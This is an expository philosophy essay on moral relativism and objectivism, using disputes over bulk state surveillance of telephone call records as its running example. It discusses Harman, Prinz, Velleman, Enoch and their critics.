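# Moral Relativism and Objective Standards in Disputes over State Surveillance

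## What relativism, objectivity and state surveillance mean

Moral relativism is the view that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to the standards of some group, usually a society or a culture. Its main rival, moral objectivism, holds that some moral judgments are true regardless of what any group accepts. The dispute is old. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* retells a story from Herodotus in which the Persian king Darius asks some Greeks what price would persuade them to eat their dead fathers, as a people called the Callatiae did. The Greeks refuse at any price, and the Callatiae are just as horrified at the thought of burning their own dead fathers. In 1947, during the United Nations debate on human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that "standards and values are relative to the culture from which they derive".

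State surveillance is a practical case of this dispute. Governments cite national security to justify monitoring populations, and people at home and abroad cite privacy in objecting to it. One side may be right, and reasons and evidence could in principle show it, or the two sides may start from values so different that no argument could reconcile them.

### The call-records case

Suppose a government tries to find terrorists by keeping a record of every telephone call in its country for a year. The records show which number called which, when, and for how long, but not what anyone said. When the security service identifies a terrorist, it looks up whom that person called, and whom those people called. A defender of the programme, a citizen whose tradition puts family and community first, thinks it is right. A critic from another country, where tradition puts individual freedom first, thinks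 it is wrong.

The two people are invented, but the programme closely resembles real ones. The US National Security Agency collected records of domestic calls in bulk from 2006 under the Patriot Act, according to the National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015), a study by an expert committee for the US intelligence services. In October 2022 the French prime minister ordered the retention of certain connection data for a year on grounds of national security, in *Décret n° 2022-1327 du 17 octobre 2022*, published in the official gazette, the Journal officiel.

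### Targeted and bulk surveillance

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Surveillance Ethics* defines surveillance as close and sustained attention to a person or group for a particular reason. The entry treats surveillance as ethically neutral in itself, so calling a practice surveillance does not show that it is wrong. The definition fits a tap on a suspect's telephone better than it fits the call records, since the state pays no close attention to most of the people in its files and may never look at their records.

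Targeted surveillance, the monitoring of named suspects, is usually contrasted with bulk surveillance, the collection of data about whole populations. The boundary is hard to draw. A US presidential directive of 2014 defined bulk collection as collection without "discriminants", meaning identifiers or search terms that narrow what an agency takes in. The National Research Council committee pointed out that, under this definition, collection using a discriminant as broad as "Syria" would count as targeted, even though it would take in data about vast numbers of people of no interest. The committee preferred to call collection bulk if a significant portion of the data has no connection with current targets. It admitted that "significant" is vague and that there is no sharp line between the two kinds. The call-records programme is clearly bulk collection despite this vagueness. It would still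 be bulk if the government left the records with the telephone companies, at least under a broad definition that David Anderson, then the UK's reviewer of terrorism legislation, gave in 2016. The European Union report *Surveillance by intelligence services* quotes Anderson's view that a power is a bulk power whoever stores the data.

The committee's reason for keeping records of people whom nobody suspects was that an agency can look up past calls only if it has already collected the records. Someone who becomes a suspect today may have made the relevant calls months ago, and no software can fully make up for records that nobody kept. This supports the defender's case but does not settle it, because the committee expressly left open whether the gain in privacy from collecting less would be worth the loss of information.

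The two kinds of surveillance also invite different justifications. An official can defend tapping a suspect's telephone by pointing to something about the suspect. Most people in a bulk database have done nothing wrong, so its defenders must appeal to the benefit for everyone. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2021), in *Truth-seeking and the principles of discrimination, necessity, proportionality and reciprocity*, argues that reading a known terrorist's messages infringes a right to privacy with good reason, while reading those of a citizen known to be innocent, on the off-chance of learning something, violates it. Yet he also allows an agency to read the messages of a terrorist's innocent relative without consent. Innocence alone therefore does not rule out surveillance, so justifying it also depends on tests such as necessity (whether less intrusive means would do) and proportionality (whether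 the harm is excessive for the expected good).

### Why "national security" is an elastic term

The defender's argument relies on "national security", a phrase with no fixed meaning. In *“National Security” as an Ambiguous Symbol*, the political scientist Arnold Wolfers (1952) feared that the phrase let people give whatever policy they favoured "an attractive and possibly deceptive name". The phrase is ambiguous partly because security can mean the absence of threats to what a nation values, which is objective, or the absence of fear, which is subjective. A nation's fear may not match the threat it faces. After the First World War, for example, France demanded extra guarantees against attack, and other powers suspected hysteria. Wolfers thought that even when people mean security in the objective sense, they can only estimate the chance of a future attack, not measure it.

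The meaning of the phrase also varies with what a state sets out to protect. This usually includes at least independence and territory, but Wolfers noted that states that had secured these went on to protect foreign investments, markets and vaguely bounded "regions of special interest". According to a history of the term in Defense One (2019), a writer named Earle preferred "security" to "defense" before the United States entered the Second World War because it included measures to prevent trouble. Such measures have no obvious limit. Miller, who calls the concept "ill-defined, indeterminate, shifting", observes that the US National Intelligence Strategy even lists promoting American prosperity among its purposes.

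Miller's working definition is narrower, requiring that national security intelligence at least concern serious threats to the state itself or to one of its fundamental political, military or criminal justice institutions. Terrorism can meet that description, but other uses of the same kind of data are more doubtful. Cox (2026), in *ICE Is Paying AT&T to Dig Through a Mountain of Call Records*, reported that the US immigration enforcement agency was buying access to AT&T's data and analytical services, in what experts and lawmakers called a mass surveillance programme. Accepting the call-records programme as a weapon against terrorists does not commit someone to accepting the immigration agency's programme, even if an official describes both as matters of national security.

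### Relativism, tolerance and objectivism

"Relativism" can refer to several claims, which people often accept or reject together. Descriptive relativism is the empirical claim that societies disagree deeply and widely about morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) adds that these disagreements must be much more significant than any agreements, which makes the claim far stronger than the truism that customs vary. Metaethical relativism, which is what philosophers usually mean by "relativism", is the claim that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to the standards of some group. The norm of tolerance is a claim about conduct. When reasoning cannot resolve a moral disagreement, it forbids interfering with actions based on moral judgments one rejects, but it allows disapproval of them.

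None of these claims entails another, as the call-records case shows. Even if the critic's country and the defender's disagree deeply, and most countries side with one or the other, it does not follow that each is right by its own standards. One of them may simply be wrong, just as not all the views people have held about the origin of the human species are correct. Nor does it follow that the critic's government should leave the other alone. Conversely, if every society came to approve of the programme, descriptive relativism would lose an example, but the approval might still be correct only relative to standards that they all happened to share.

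Relativism does not imply tolerance, though people often expect it to. "We should not interfere" is a moral judgment, so a relativist must hold that it is true relative to some standards and perhaps false relative to others. If a society believes it has a duty to stop mass surveillance everywhere, relativism gives it no reason not to interfere in other countries. Tolerance also doesn't require relativism or deep moral disagreement, since an objectivist can think another state's surveillance programme is wrong and still think, on liberal grounds, that outsiders should not interfere.

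The objectivist also believes that reasonable and informed people can know some of the moral truths that hold regardless of what groups accept. This does not mean that every moral question has a clear answer or that people will come to agree. Most importantly, objectivism differs from moral absolutism, the claim that some moral rule, such as a right to privacy, has no exceptions. The critic would be an absolutist if they held that no threat could ever excuse collecting innocent people's records. But an objectivist may say that a grave enough threat does excuse it, and that this is true for everyone. The defender may therefore be an objectivist, convinced that the programme is right and that the critic has missed something.

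Relativists have to say whose standards count. Appraiser relativism uses the standards of the person judging. The critic's "this is wrong" may then be true by the critic's standards and the defender's "this is right" true by the defender's, which would make this a faultless disagreement, one in which neither side has made a mistake. Agent relativism uses the standards of the person judged, here the officials who run the programme. If their society's standards permit the programme, the critic is mistaken in calling it wrong, however faithfully the critic applies the standards of their own society. MIT OpenCourseWare's *My Notes on Lyons, “Ethical Relativism and the Problem of Incoherence”* discusses the distinction in connection with an old worry about how two judgments could both be valid if Alice judges Claudia's abortion wrong and Barbara judges it not wrong. Agent relativism avoids this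 worry in the call-records case because it yields a single verdict on the programme, but that verdict makes one of the two parties wrong. Appraiser relativism is more common among philosophers, and it is the version that makes the dispute look insoluble.

### What relativism is not

A moral sceptic holds that nobody ever has good grounds for accepting or rejecting a moral judgment. In the call-records case, the sceptic says that neither the critic nor the defender has any justification, while the relativist says that both may have it. As the philosopher J. David Velleman argues in *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, relativists must assert that there are local moralities as well as deny that there is a universal one, because otherwise their view is just nihilism.

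Expressivism, the theory that moral judgments express attitudes instead of describing facts, is closer to relativism and easier to confuse with it. On this theory, the critic's "this is wrong" resembles a boo, and the two parties disagree as people do when their desires cannot both be satisfied. Neither says anything true, at least not in the robust sense that relativists intend when they speak of truth relative to a standard. An expressivist also need not think that the critic's principles apply only within the critic's own country. Gilbert Harman, a philosopher who defends relativism, makes this point about emotivism, an early version of expressivism. In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, Harman (1978) writes that an emotivist can, and no doubt will, suppose that the principles he accepts apply to everyone.

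The same moral principle can require different acts in different circumstances. In Harman's example, Jack owes George ten dollars and Mary does not, because Jack borrowed the money, but both have the same duty to pay their debts. Similarly, people in England ought to drive on the left and people in France on the right, but the same rule about following law and custom applies to both. Harman therefore holds that two people are subject to different moral demands, in the sense relevant to relativism, only if the difference can't be explained by their situations and a more basic demand that applies to both.

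Disputes about surveillance often blur this point. *Données de connexion* (2021), a press release from the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, reports the court's April 2021 ruling that the existing threat to national security justified the general retention of connection data "today". A country that faced no such threat could apply the same reasoning and reach the opposite result. That does not make the reasoning relativist, whether or not it is good.

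### Four sources of the disagreement

The critic and the defender may disagree about the facts. The critic may think that the records have hardly ever helped to stop an attack and that officials will eventually use them against political opponents, while the defender thinks that they have saved many lives and that the safeguards work. If so, the disagreement would end once both knew the truth about the programme. That may never happen, because secrecy keeps much of the evidence from the public. Even the National Research Council committee saw only an incomplete, unclassified set of examples of how agencies use such data. The disagreement would still be about the facts, even if missing evidence kept it from being settled.

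Or they may apply the same value to different circumstances. Suppose both want people to live without fear. The critic is thinking of a peaceful country where people remember the secret police, and the defender is thinking of a country where bombs go off in markets. Each may be right about the country they have in mind, and the conflict disappears once they say which one they mean.

A harder possibility is that the critic and the defender share their values but rank them differently. Both care about privacy and safety from attack, but the critic would accept somewhat more danger for the sake of privacy, and the defender would not. The philosopher David Wong thinks this kind of difference usually lies behind what he calls moral ambivalence, in which a person disagrees with someone else's moral view but recognises it as reasonable.

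Finally, their basic values may differ. Wong contrasts rights-centred moralities, which rest on individual freedom, with relationship-centred ones, which rest on the goods of family and community. The critic may believe that each person has a right, against everyone else, to control their own affairs. The defender may value privacy only where it helps families and neighbours live well together. It is hard to see how the critic could prove their view without already assuming the importance of the individual.

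Philosophers call a person's or group's basic values, together with their order of priority, a moral framework. Two frameworks differ only if they contain different basic values or rank them differently. Only these differences could therefore produce irreducible disagreement, the kind that would remain if both sides had the same facts and reasoned without error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) discusses much the same thing as "radical" disagreement. Differences between frameworks need not produce it, because people sometimes revise their priorities when they notice that these do not fit with their other beliefs, and objectivists will expect this to happen often. Even an irreducible disagreement need not be faultless, since one side might hold a false moral belief that no further fact or argument would change.

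A thought experiment helps to tell the sources of disagreement apart. The critic and the defender both assume that the programme will prevent one serious attack every ten years and that no official will ever misuse it. If the critic then drops the objection, the dispute was about facts. If not, it is probably about their moral frameworks. However, fear of terrorism or of the police may be shaping either party's priorities, and philosophers disagree about whether, or when, emotional influence on a moral judgment counts as an error.

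## The case that judgments of surveillance are true only relative to a group

Suppose the critic and the defender of the call-records programme settle every question of fact between them and still disagree. An objectivist will say that at least one of them is mistaken, while a relativist thinks there may be no mistake to find. The usual reason for thinking so is an argument from disagreement, which runs roughly as follows:

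1. Societies disagree deeply and widely about morality.
2. Some of these disagreements would remain even if both sides had the same facts and reasoned without error.
3. The best explanation of such disagreements is that moral judgments are true only relative to the standards of some group.
4. So moral judgments, including judgments of surveillance, are probably true only relative to the standards of some group.

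### What each premise requires

Two societies disagree about whether something is wrong only if they mean the same thing by "wrong". In *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, Dogramaci (2021) doubts that communities remote from each other mean the same thing. Perhaps ancient Egyptians and Aztecs had different concepts of what is permissible, so neither denied what the other affirmed about human sacrifice. Donald Davidson had a more general argument, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If foreigners seem to hold countless false beliefs about trees, we have probably mistranslated their word for "tree". If the same is true of their word for "wrong", extensive moral disagreement is impossible. Relativists can reply that "wrong" may be more like "amusing". We know that people laugh at different things, so we don't assume a mistranslation when they do.

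These doubts hardly affect the call-records case. Lawyers and officials in modern states translate each other's laws and negotiate treaties, so they would probably have noticed by now if they meant different things by "wrong". It is less certain that their disagreement is deep, and survey evidence can help show whether it is.

The second premise rules out hidden mistakes as the source of disagreement. Objectivists suspect that passion, prejudice, ideology or self-interest lies behind most lasting moral disagreements. In disputes over surveillance, for example, a security service has a budget to protect, and a critic may belong to a party that the service once spied on. But it is hard to show empirically that self-interest causes a disagreement. Harman points out that typical middle-class Americans accept a moral demand not to make animals suffer needlessly. A typical Hopi accepted no such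 strong demand, according to the philosopher Richard Brandt's study of this Native American people. Harman thinks that neither ignorance nor bad reasoning explains the difference.

Harman counts only nonmoral failings as mistakes, such as ignorance of nonmoral facts, confusion or mental illness. An objectivist who thinks that people can be blind to moral truths, as some are to colours, could therefore accept the second premise and still say that the defender is wrong.

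The argument depends mostly on its third premise. The philosopher J. L. Mackie, whom Dogramaci quotes, found it easier to explain the differences between moral codes by supposing that the codes "reflect ways of life" than by supposing that most societies perceive objective values badly. On this view, the defender and the critic judge the programme differently because of how people live in their own countries. But this explanation doesn't require relative truth. Mackie himself concluded that moral judgments are simply false, and a sceptic or an expressivist could also accept his explanation. Relativists need a further reason to think that moral judgments are true relative to something, and the theories of Gilbert Harman, Jesse Prinz and J. David Velleman each supply one.

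### Harman's implicit agreements

Harman (2015), in *Una defensa del relativismo moral*, the Spanish edition of an essay from 1975, argues that morality arises when the members of a group reach an implicit agreement about their relations with one another. Such an agreement exists when each member intends to keep to certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to do so too. Harman thinks it makes no more sense to ask whether an act is wrong apart from any agreement than to ask whether a dog is large apart from any comparison class, since the same dog may be large for a chihuahua but small for dogs in general.

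The theory covers only what Harman calls inner judgments. These say that someone ought or ought not to do something, or that it was right or wrong of them to do it. Such a judgment implies that the person has reasons to act, and that the speaker endorses those reasons. Harman assumes that reasons come from a person's goals, desires and intentions, and that rationality alone does not provide them. He therefore treats the moral "ought" as a relation between four things, which he writes as

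Ought (A, D, C, M).

For Harman, the inner judgment that agent A ought to do D means roughly that, given considerations C and A's motivating attitudes M, the best reasons support A's doing D. In ordinary inner judgments, the speaker, the audience and the agent all share M. Harman hypothesizes that M consists of intentions to keep an agreement.

Harman gives the example of a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who has learned from childhood to despise everyone outside the "family". The employee's next job is to kill a bank manager named Bernard J. Ortcutt. Harman thinks it would be a misuse of language to say that this man ought not to kill Ortcutt, because nothing in his motives gives him a reason to refrain. We can still call him a criminal and send the police after him.

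Suppose the critic tells the officials who run the call-records programme, "You ought not to keep these records." On Harman's theory, this remark makes sense only if the officials share an agreement with the critic. If their agreement values privacy only where it helps families live well together, the remark may be out of place. But the critic can also say that the programme is unjust, or that no such programme ought to exist. Harman expressly excludes both kinds of judgment from his thesis, and he neither affirms nor denies that some moralities are objectively better than others. Public criticism of surveillance often targets laws and institutions, so his theory covers less of the dispute than it first seems to.

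Harman's main evidence that the shared attitudes come from an agreement is that people treat the duty not to harm as much stricter than the duty to help. Most people think, for example, that a doctor may not cut up one healthy patient to save five others with the organs, although doctors have a duty to help as many patients as they can. Harman explains the difference as a compromise that people of unequal power and wealth reached through tacit bargaining. Everyone gains from a rule against harming others, but a strong duty to help would mostly benefit the poor and the weak at the expense of the rich and the strong, who would resist it. The likely result is a strict rule against harm and a weaker duty of mutual aid.

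The critic relies on a similar ranking when arguing that the state may not wrong millions of innocent callers to protect the few whom an attack would kill. If Harman is right, this ranking reflects a bargain, and a society in which everyone expected to need protection might have reached a different one. The critic and the defender may also disagree about whether keeping someone's call records harms them, and Harman's account does not settle that question.

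Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism*, attacks both parts of the theory. If someone told the gangster that he ought to kill Ortcutt, he would understand and agree, so it should also make sense to tell him that he ought not to. That statement is meaningful even if making it is pointless because he will not listen. The same would be true of criticizing officials whom the critic cannot persuade. Lomasky also objects that self-interested rich people would not accept the bargain, since they would refuse even a weak duty of charity. And a strong but poor person might well reject a rule against harming the weak and rich. Lomasky prefers to explain the ranking by natural rights. Harming people interferes with their leading their own lives, and a theory that takes individuals seriously will forbid that regardless of what anyone has agreed.

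Harman presents the bargain as a hypothesis that explains what other theories cannot, so a rival theory that explains the ranking equally well removes much of his reason for accepting the hypothesis. These objections do not refute relativism, and Lomasky (1980) disclaims that aim in *Relativism and Rights*.

### Prinz's sentiments

In *Morality is a Culturally Conditioned Response*, Prinz argues that children acquire values before they can reason well, as parents punish them, withdraw affection or make them notice the distress they have caused. On his account, to think an act wrong is, roughly, to be disposed to feel anger or disgust when others do it, and guilt or shame when one does it oneself. Because basic values are themselves emotional attitudes, fear of terrorism does not distort a surveillance defender's basic values merely by shaping them, though an objectivist may think it does.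 Prinz (2007) adds that an act's rightness or wrongness consists in people's dispositions of this kind, so "It is wrong" can be true when one person says it and false when another does.

Some evidence comes from psychology. In a study by Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, 80% of American college students said that consensual sex between adult siblings was wrong, even if the siblings used contraception and no one was harmed. Simone Schnall and colleagues found that bad smells, filth and disgusting films could make people judge unrelated acts more harshly. James Blair found that psychopaths, who have profound emotional deficits, treat moral rules as mere conventions.

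On this theory, both parties in the call-records case are right if the programme angers the critic, who would be ashamed to work on it, while the defender would be ashamed to have let an attack happen by not collecting the records. They can still argue, but each can appeal only to feelings the other already has. The critic might compare the security service to a neighbour who writes down the name of every visitor to the street. If the defender finds such a neighbour repellent, the comparison may be persuasive. If not, Prinz thinks that reason alone cannot supply the missing value.

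On this theory, the group matters only because people who grow up together tend to acquire the same sentiments. Two citizens of one country with different sentiments could disagree about surveillance as irreducibly as the critic and the defender. Judgments of surveillance are therefore, strictly, true relative to persons, and culture explains why their truth so often varies by group.

The experiments support relativism less strongly than they support the claim that emotions influence moral judgment, which an objectivist can accept. Someone who judges a stranger more harshly because the room smells bad seems to be making a mistake. Prinz can say that only settled dispositions count, not passing moods. But that is a philosophical theory of wrongness, which psychology cannot establish by showing what goes on in people when they judge.

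### Velleman's local reasons

Velleman writes in *Foundations for Moral Relativism* that the case for relativism "is not an argument; it's a pair of observations". The observations are that people live by incompatible moral norms and that nobody has ever shown one set of norms to be valid for everyone. Velleman tries to explain how a morality that holds only locally could still have authority over anyone.

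People who live together need to understand one another quickly, so the members of a community converge on ordinary ways of thinking, feeling and acting. Velleman holds that considerations get their force as reasons from this drive to understand one another. Reasons therefore depend on a community as directions depend on a starting point. "Straight ahead" can be the correct way to Washington Square for someone walking south on Fifth Avenue, but it makes no sense to ask which directions are correct without a starting point. Similarly, the defender's community may have a real reason to keep call records while the critic's community has none.

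According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Velleman also argues that communities construct different types of action. Keeping call records might count as public record-keeping in the defender's country, like taking a census, but as spying on citizens in the critic's country, like opening their letters. The two communities would then have no common type of action to disagree about straightforwardly, although each could see what the other's computers were doing.

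This picture suits isolated communities better than modern states. The defender surely knows what it is to spy on someone, and can consider whether the programme is a case of it. Velleman admits that communities do not really have clear boundaries and that people belong to more than one, but finds it helpful to write as if neither were true. The theory also does not treat all ways of life as equally good. Some are more advanced because they do more to help people understand one another, a standard that applies within every community, though Velleman does not regard it as a moral one. (David Wong's related theory uses the functions of morality to set limits on which moralities can be true.)

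### Contextualism and truth relativism

Relativists also disagree about what the word "wrong" means when the critic and the defender use it. According to contextualism, its content changes with the speaker, as the content of "I" does. When Jack says "I am sick", his remark is true if Jack is sick, whether or not his listener is. Harman, in *Relativism Truth and Testing*, gives the example of Jill, who looks down at him from Saturn and says that he is moving. He would not call her remark false just because he is at rest relative to his own surroundings. Similarly, a contextualist takes the critic to mean that the programme is wrong by the critic's standards, and the defender to mean that it is not wrong by the defender's, so each can accept that the other has spoken truly.

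According to truth relativism, the critic asserts the same claim that the defender denies, but whether it is true depends on who is assessing it. Weatherson and Shirreff (2017), in *Relativism*, describe the view as making truth relative to a context of assessment as well as to the context in which someone speaks. On this view, "the programme is wrong" is true when assessed by the critic's standards and false when assessed by the defender's.

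Simple contextualists and truth relativists disagree about what follows when people change their minds. Suppose the defender comes to share the critic's moral framework and says, "I was wrong about the programme." For a simple contextualist, the earlier statement was about the defender's earlier standards, so it is still true and the defender has nothing to take back. For a truth relativist, the statement is false by the standards the defender now holds, so the defender is right to take it back.

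### Whether diversity proves anything

Scientists disagree too, and nobody concludes that all their theories are true. Relativists can accept this, since their argument also needs the second and third premises. Prinz adds that the comparison with science fails. He argues that scientific theories differ because of poor instruments and incomplete observations, and converge as these improve. Moral differences do not follow differences in observation, he argues, and when societies converge morally, it is usually because one has dominated the other. He points out that Western slavery grew after the Enlightenment and attributes its end to industrialisation and a wage-based economy. But Americans were already arguing against slavery before the Civil War, and some may have come to reject it by seeing what their existing values implied, so Prinz's history does not rule out that reasoning helped end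 it.

Objectivists also say that societies share more values than they seem to, but apply them in different circumstances. Prinz replies that circumstances rarely justify the practices they are supposed to explain. Scarcity may have led some Inuit to practise infanticide, but people who explain it this way don't think that poverty justifies killing children elsewhere. He concludes that hard circumstances help to make values different. In the surveillance dispute, decades of bombing could teach the defender's compatriots to rank safety above privacy. If they kept that ranking long after the bombing stopped, a difference in circumstances would have become a difference in moral frameworks.

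Even so, surveillance is not a very good example for Prinz, because many people would change their opinion of the call-records programme if they learned that it had stopped fifty attacks, or none. To that extent, their judgments do follow observation.

### Whether the disagreement vanishes

If contextualism is true, it is hard to see what the critic and the defender disagree about. They are like two people in different countries, one of whom says that something is illegal while the other says it is not. Both are right, without contradicting each other. Yet relativism was supposed to explain a disagreement. According to *Relativism and Disagreement*, this is the main objection truth relativists make to contextualism.

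Harman partly accepts the objection. When two relativists argue about whether something is wrong, each presupposes that they mean the same moral demands. If they do, their disagreement is real. Otherwise they have been talking past each other and should stop saying simply that it is or isn't wrong. Most people who argue about surveillance are probably not relativists, and Harman treats their judgments as a modern physicist treats a Newtonian's statements about mass. The Newtonian wrongly assumes that an object's mass is the same in every frame of reference, but we still count the statement as right if it is correct for the Newtonian's own frame. In this sense, the critic and the defender may both be right even though their judgments really conflict.

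Velleman goes further and argues that faultless disagreement is impossible. On his view, communities with different moralities do not dispute any proposition, but they still disagree about what to do. Much of politics may require only that kind of disagreement. If the two countries were negotiating a treaty on sharing call records, they would have to decide whether to keep the records, whatever each meant by "wrong".

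Truth relativism preserves a stronger conflict. *Baghramian and Coliva, Relativism*, a discussion of a book by those two philosophers, uses the example of whether licorice is tasty. The two parties assess accuracy by different tastes, but both can agree that if one assertion is accurate, the other is not. This makes it harder to say that neither party has made a mistake. By the standards of a critic of surveillance, its defender has said something false. A third person assessing the dispute must also use some standards, and no standards make both statements true. The truth relativist can say only that each party is right as assessed by that party's own standards, which is less comforting than saying that both are right.

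To test how strongly people feel that such disputes have only one right answer, researchers have described a moral disagreement and asked whether more than one party could be correct. In work by Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, people were more likely to say that only one could be correct when they thought the parties shared a culture than when the parties came from very different cultures. This is somewhat encouraging for contextualists. If people already half expect "wrong" to mean something different in distant cultures, contextualists are not explaining away a firm conviction that only one party can be correct. Relativists can also stop claiming to describe what people already believe, and argue instead that people ought to believe relativism.

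### Whether relativism undermines itself

Some critics define relativism as the view that there are no universal moral principles and that everyone ought to follow the principles of their own group. The second claim looks like a universal moral principle, so it contradicts the first. Harman agrees that this version fails, but sees no reason for relativists to adopt it. His thesis concerns the logical form of certain judgments, not how people should act.

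A better objection is that the argument from disagreement also applies to relativism. Philosophers have long argued about relativism and seem no closer to agreement than the critic and the defender. If irreducible disagreement about surveillance is a reason to deny that there is an objective truth about it, irreducible disagreement about relativism should be a reason to deny that relativism is objectively true.

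Relativists can accept this conclusion and say that relativism is true only relative to some philosophical frameworks, but then an objectivist with a different framework need not accept relativism. Otherwise, relativists have to show that the two disputes differ, for example by arguing that reason can settle questions about the nature of morality but not the deepest moral questions. Harman and Prinz need the second kind of reply because they contrast morality with the natural sciences, which they regard as objective.

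If that reply is right, nobody can infer relativism merely from the failure of moral arguments to end in agreement. Relativists must also identify something about moral judgments in particular that makes their truth relative, such as a dependence on agreements or sentiments. An objectivist who rejects those theories can admit that the critic and the defender may never agree about call records, and still ask why their disagreement should show any more than the endless disagreement about relativism does.

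## The case for standards that bind every state

If objectivism is true, one might expect people to agree about morality more than they do. Objectivists therefore have to explain why the critic and the defender disagree about call records. They usually say that moral questions are hard and that people can get them wrong in many ways.

### Explaining disagreement as error

In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* (2008), the philosopher David Enoch lists several causes of moral disagreement. People reason carelessly, and many cannot or will not imagine being in someone else's position. They tend to believe what suits their interests, and others manipulate them to serve interests of their own. False beliefs about the facts also explain some moral disagreements, but Enoch thinks it very unlikely that they explain them all, since teaching a Nazi about the physiology of pain would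 not make him support human rights.

Any of these errors could affect the dispute over call records. A defender who has had no reason to fear the state may not imagine how a journalist's source feels when she learns that officials can find out whom she called, and a critic who has never lived near a bombing may not imagine the fear of another. A minister who would lose office after an attack, but not after a needless intrusion, has an incentive to make voters more afraid than they should be.

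Enoch gives self-interest special weight because it also explains why people disagree more about morality than about mathematics. The philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that we ought to give almost all our money to famine relief. Whether or not they are right, believing them would be so costly that it is not surprising few people do. Mathematicians usually have much less to gain from accepting or rejecting a theorem. Enoch adds that it would be surprising if people's moral beliefs ran against their interests, for example if the American South had condemned slavery while the North defended it.

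Peter Seipel questions this explanation in *Famine, affluence, and philosophers' biases* (2020), using the same debate about famine relief. He focuses on philosophers, who may be more likely than novices to reach true moral beliefs, and concludes that objectivists should be less confident that self-interest keeps the debate going. He also raises a dilemma about abortion. If biased intuitions explain that dispute, objectivists may not be justified in their own beliefs about it. If they don't, self-interest fails to explain a dispute even when people have a great deal at stake. Objectivists face the same dilemma over surveillance, since nearly everyone has an interest both in being safe and in being left alone, and self-interest could therefore bias critics of surveillance as well as its defenders.

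One way out is to say that self-interest distorts only some moral beliefs. Smyth (2022), in *When does self-interest distort moral belief?*, gives the example of a woman who flees a violent partner and realises that he has no right to treat her this way. Her wish to escape leads her to a belief that seems true. Smyth proposes that self-interest distorts a belief when the belief supports someone's advantage over other people and the person holds it because of that advantage. The head of a security service might think the service entitled to everyone's records mainly because of the power they bring, and would then lack justification. A dissident who came to oppose surveillance after the secret police followed her would not lack it, because her belief gives her no advantage over anyone.

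Smyth's principle therefore counts more readily against the people who run a surveillance programme than against the people they watch. Its implications for an ordinary citizen like the defender are less clear. Ross Bellaby (2022), in *Redefining the security paradigm to create an intelligence ethic*, cites the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's warning that minorities often bear a disproportionate share of the burden when a state trades liberty for security. A defender who belongs to the majority might thus gain safety while other people bear most of the burden. But that would not show that the gain causes the belief, and Smyth insists that nobody can establish such causes without empirical evidence. Objectivists have not shown that their explanation of the disagreement is true, but because it is possible, relativists cannot simply assume that their own is the best.

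### Verdicts more certain than theories

One of the objectivists' positive arguments starts from an easy case. Suppose the security service learns from its call records that an opposition leader, who has never advocated violence, is having an affair. An official threatens to tell her family unless she leaves politics. Most people are surer that this is wrong than they are of any claim about what best explains moral disagreement. So if relativism implies that the blackmail is right in a state whose standards approve of it, the reasonable response is to reject relativism. This case is hypothetical, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the East German secret police, the Stasi, used surveillance to suppress open dissent.

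Enoch argues in *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)* that approval cannot make such things right. Top hats would come back into fashion if everyone wore and admired them, but smoking would still cause cancer even if everyone thought it harmless. Likewise, he thinks discrimination against women would be just as wrong in a society that accepted it. The same seems true of blackmailing peaceful dissidents. If a state persuaded its whole population to approve of it, we would say that the population had come to believe something false.

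Enoch bases a second test on a joke in which a child is glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. The joke works because the only thing wrong with spinach, for the child, is that he dislikes it. If someone is glad not to have grown up in the eighteenth century because they would have accepted slavery, and slavery is wrong, that isn't funny. Likewise, someone who grew up after the Stasi's fall can sensibly be glad not to have learned to admire its methods.

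This argument works well against agent relativism, which holds that the standards of the officials' own society decide whether the blackmail is wrong. Appraiser relativists can escape it. They can say that the blackmail is wrong, and would be wrong even if everyone approved, because their own standards condemn it whatever anyone thinks. But they cannot say that an official who approves of it is mistaken by any standard the official must accept. People are probably less certain that the official is mistaken in this way than that the blackmail is wrong, so their certainty about the blackmail does not automatically carry over to objectivism.

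Enoch claims only that moral thinking aspires to objectivity. Many religious people's beliefs would also pass his tests, but that would not show that their religion is true. He draws the modest conclusion that objectivism should be "the view to beat", which puts the burden of proof on relativists. The argument from disagreement rests on a disputed explanation and may be too weak to meet that burden.

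### Splitting the difference

Enoch's other argument is about what people should do when they disagree. He first presented it in *How Objectivity Matters* and returned to it in his book *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). Suppose two friends want to spend the afternoon together, but one wants to play tennis and the other to see a film. They should take turns or toss a coin, and it would be wrong for either to insist. Enoch calls the underlying principle Impartiality. When a conflict is due to mere preferences, feelings or attitudes, each person should step back from their own and accept a solution that treats both equally.

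Disagreements about facts are different. If two people are walking to their grandmother's house and one of them knows the way, that person need not toss a coin to choose the road. Enoch thinks moral disagreements are like this. If two allied states run a joint intelligence centre and each wants it in its own capital, they can draw lots. But if one of them wants to use the centre's records to blackmail peaceful dissidents, the other should not agree to draw lots, or to compromise by blackmailing half of them.

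According to rival theories, moral judgments only express attitudes, or are true only because of the attitudes of those who make them. Moral conflicts would then be conflicts of attitude, and Impartiality would require the ally that objects to blackmail to compromise. The ally plainly doesn't have to, so these theories are false.

In *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, Kate Manne and Sobel object that Impartiality fails for many preferences. If you own two watches and I want both, you do not owe me one. If I would prefer more stars in the sky and you like it as it is, neither of us has any reason to become indifferent. Manne and Sobel suspect the friends should compromise because both want above all to spend the afternoon together, and that this has little to do with preferences as such. Compromise also seems right in a moral dispute when people have the same need to act together. If two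 rescuers can save a child only by acting jointly, but each thinks a different method would be slightly better morally, they should toss a coin when talking does not settle it.

Disputes over surveillance often have this structure. Legislators who all want some lawful way of tracing terrorists may disagree about whether to keep call records for two years or not at all, and settle on one year. Nobody thinks this compromise shows that they were expressing tastes. Enoch admits that Impartiality has exceptions and that he cannot say exactly where it applies. He could add that legislators compromise because refusing would have bad practical consequences, which he already asks us to set aside. But then we need a case in which preferences conflict and nothing else is at stake, which is hard to construct.

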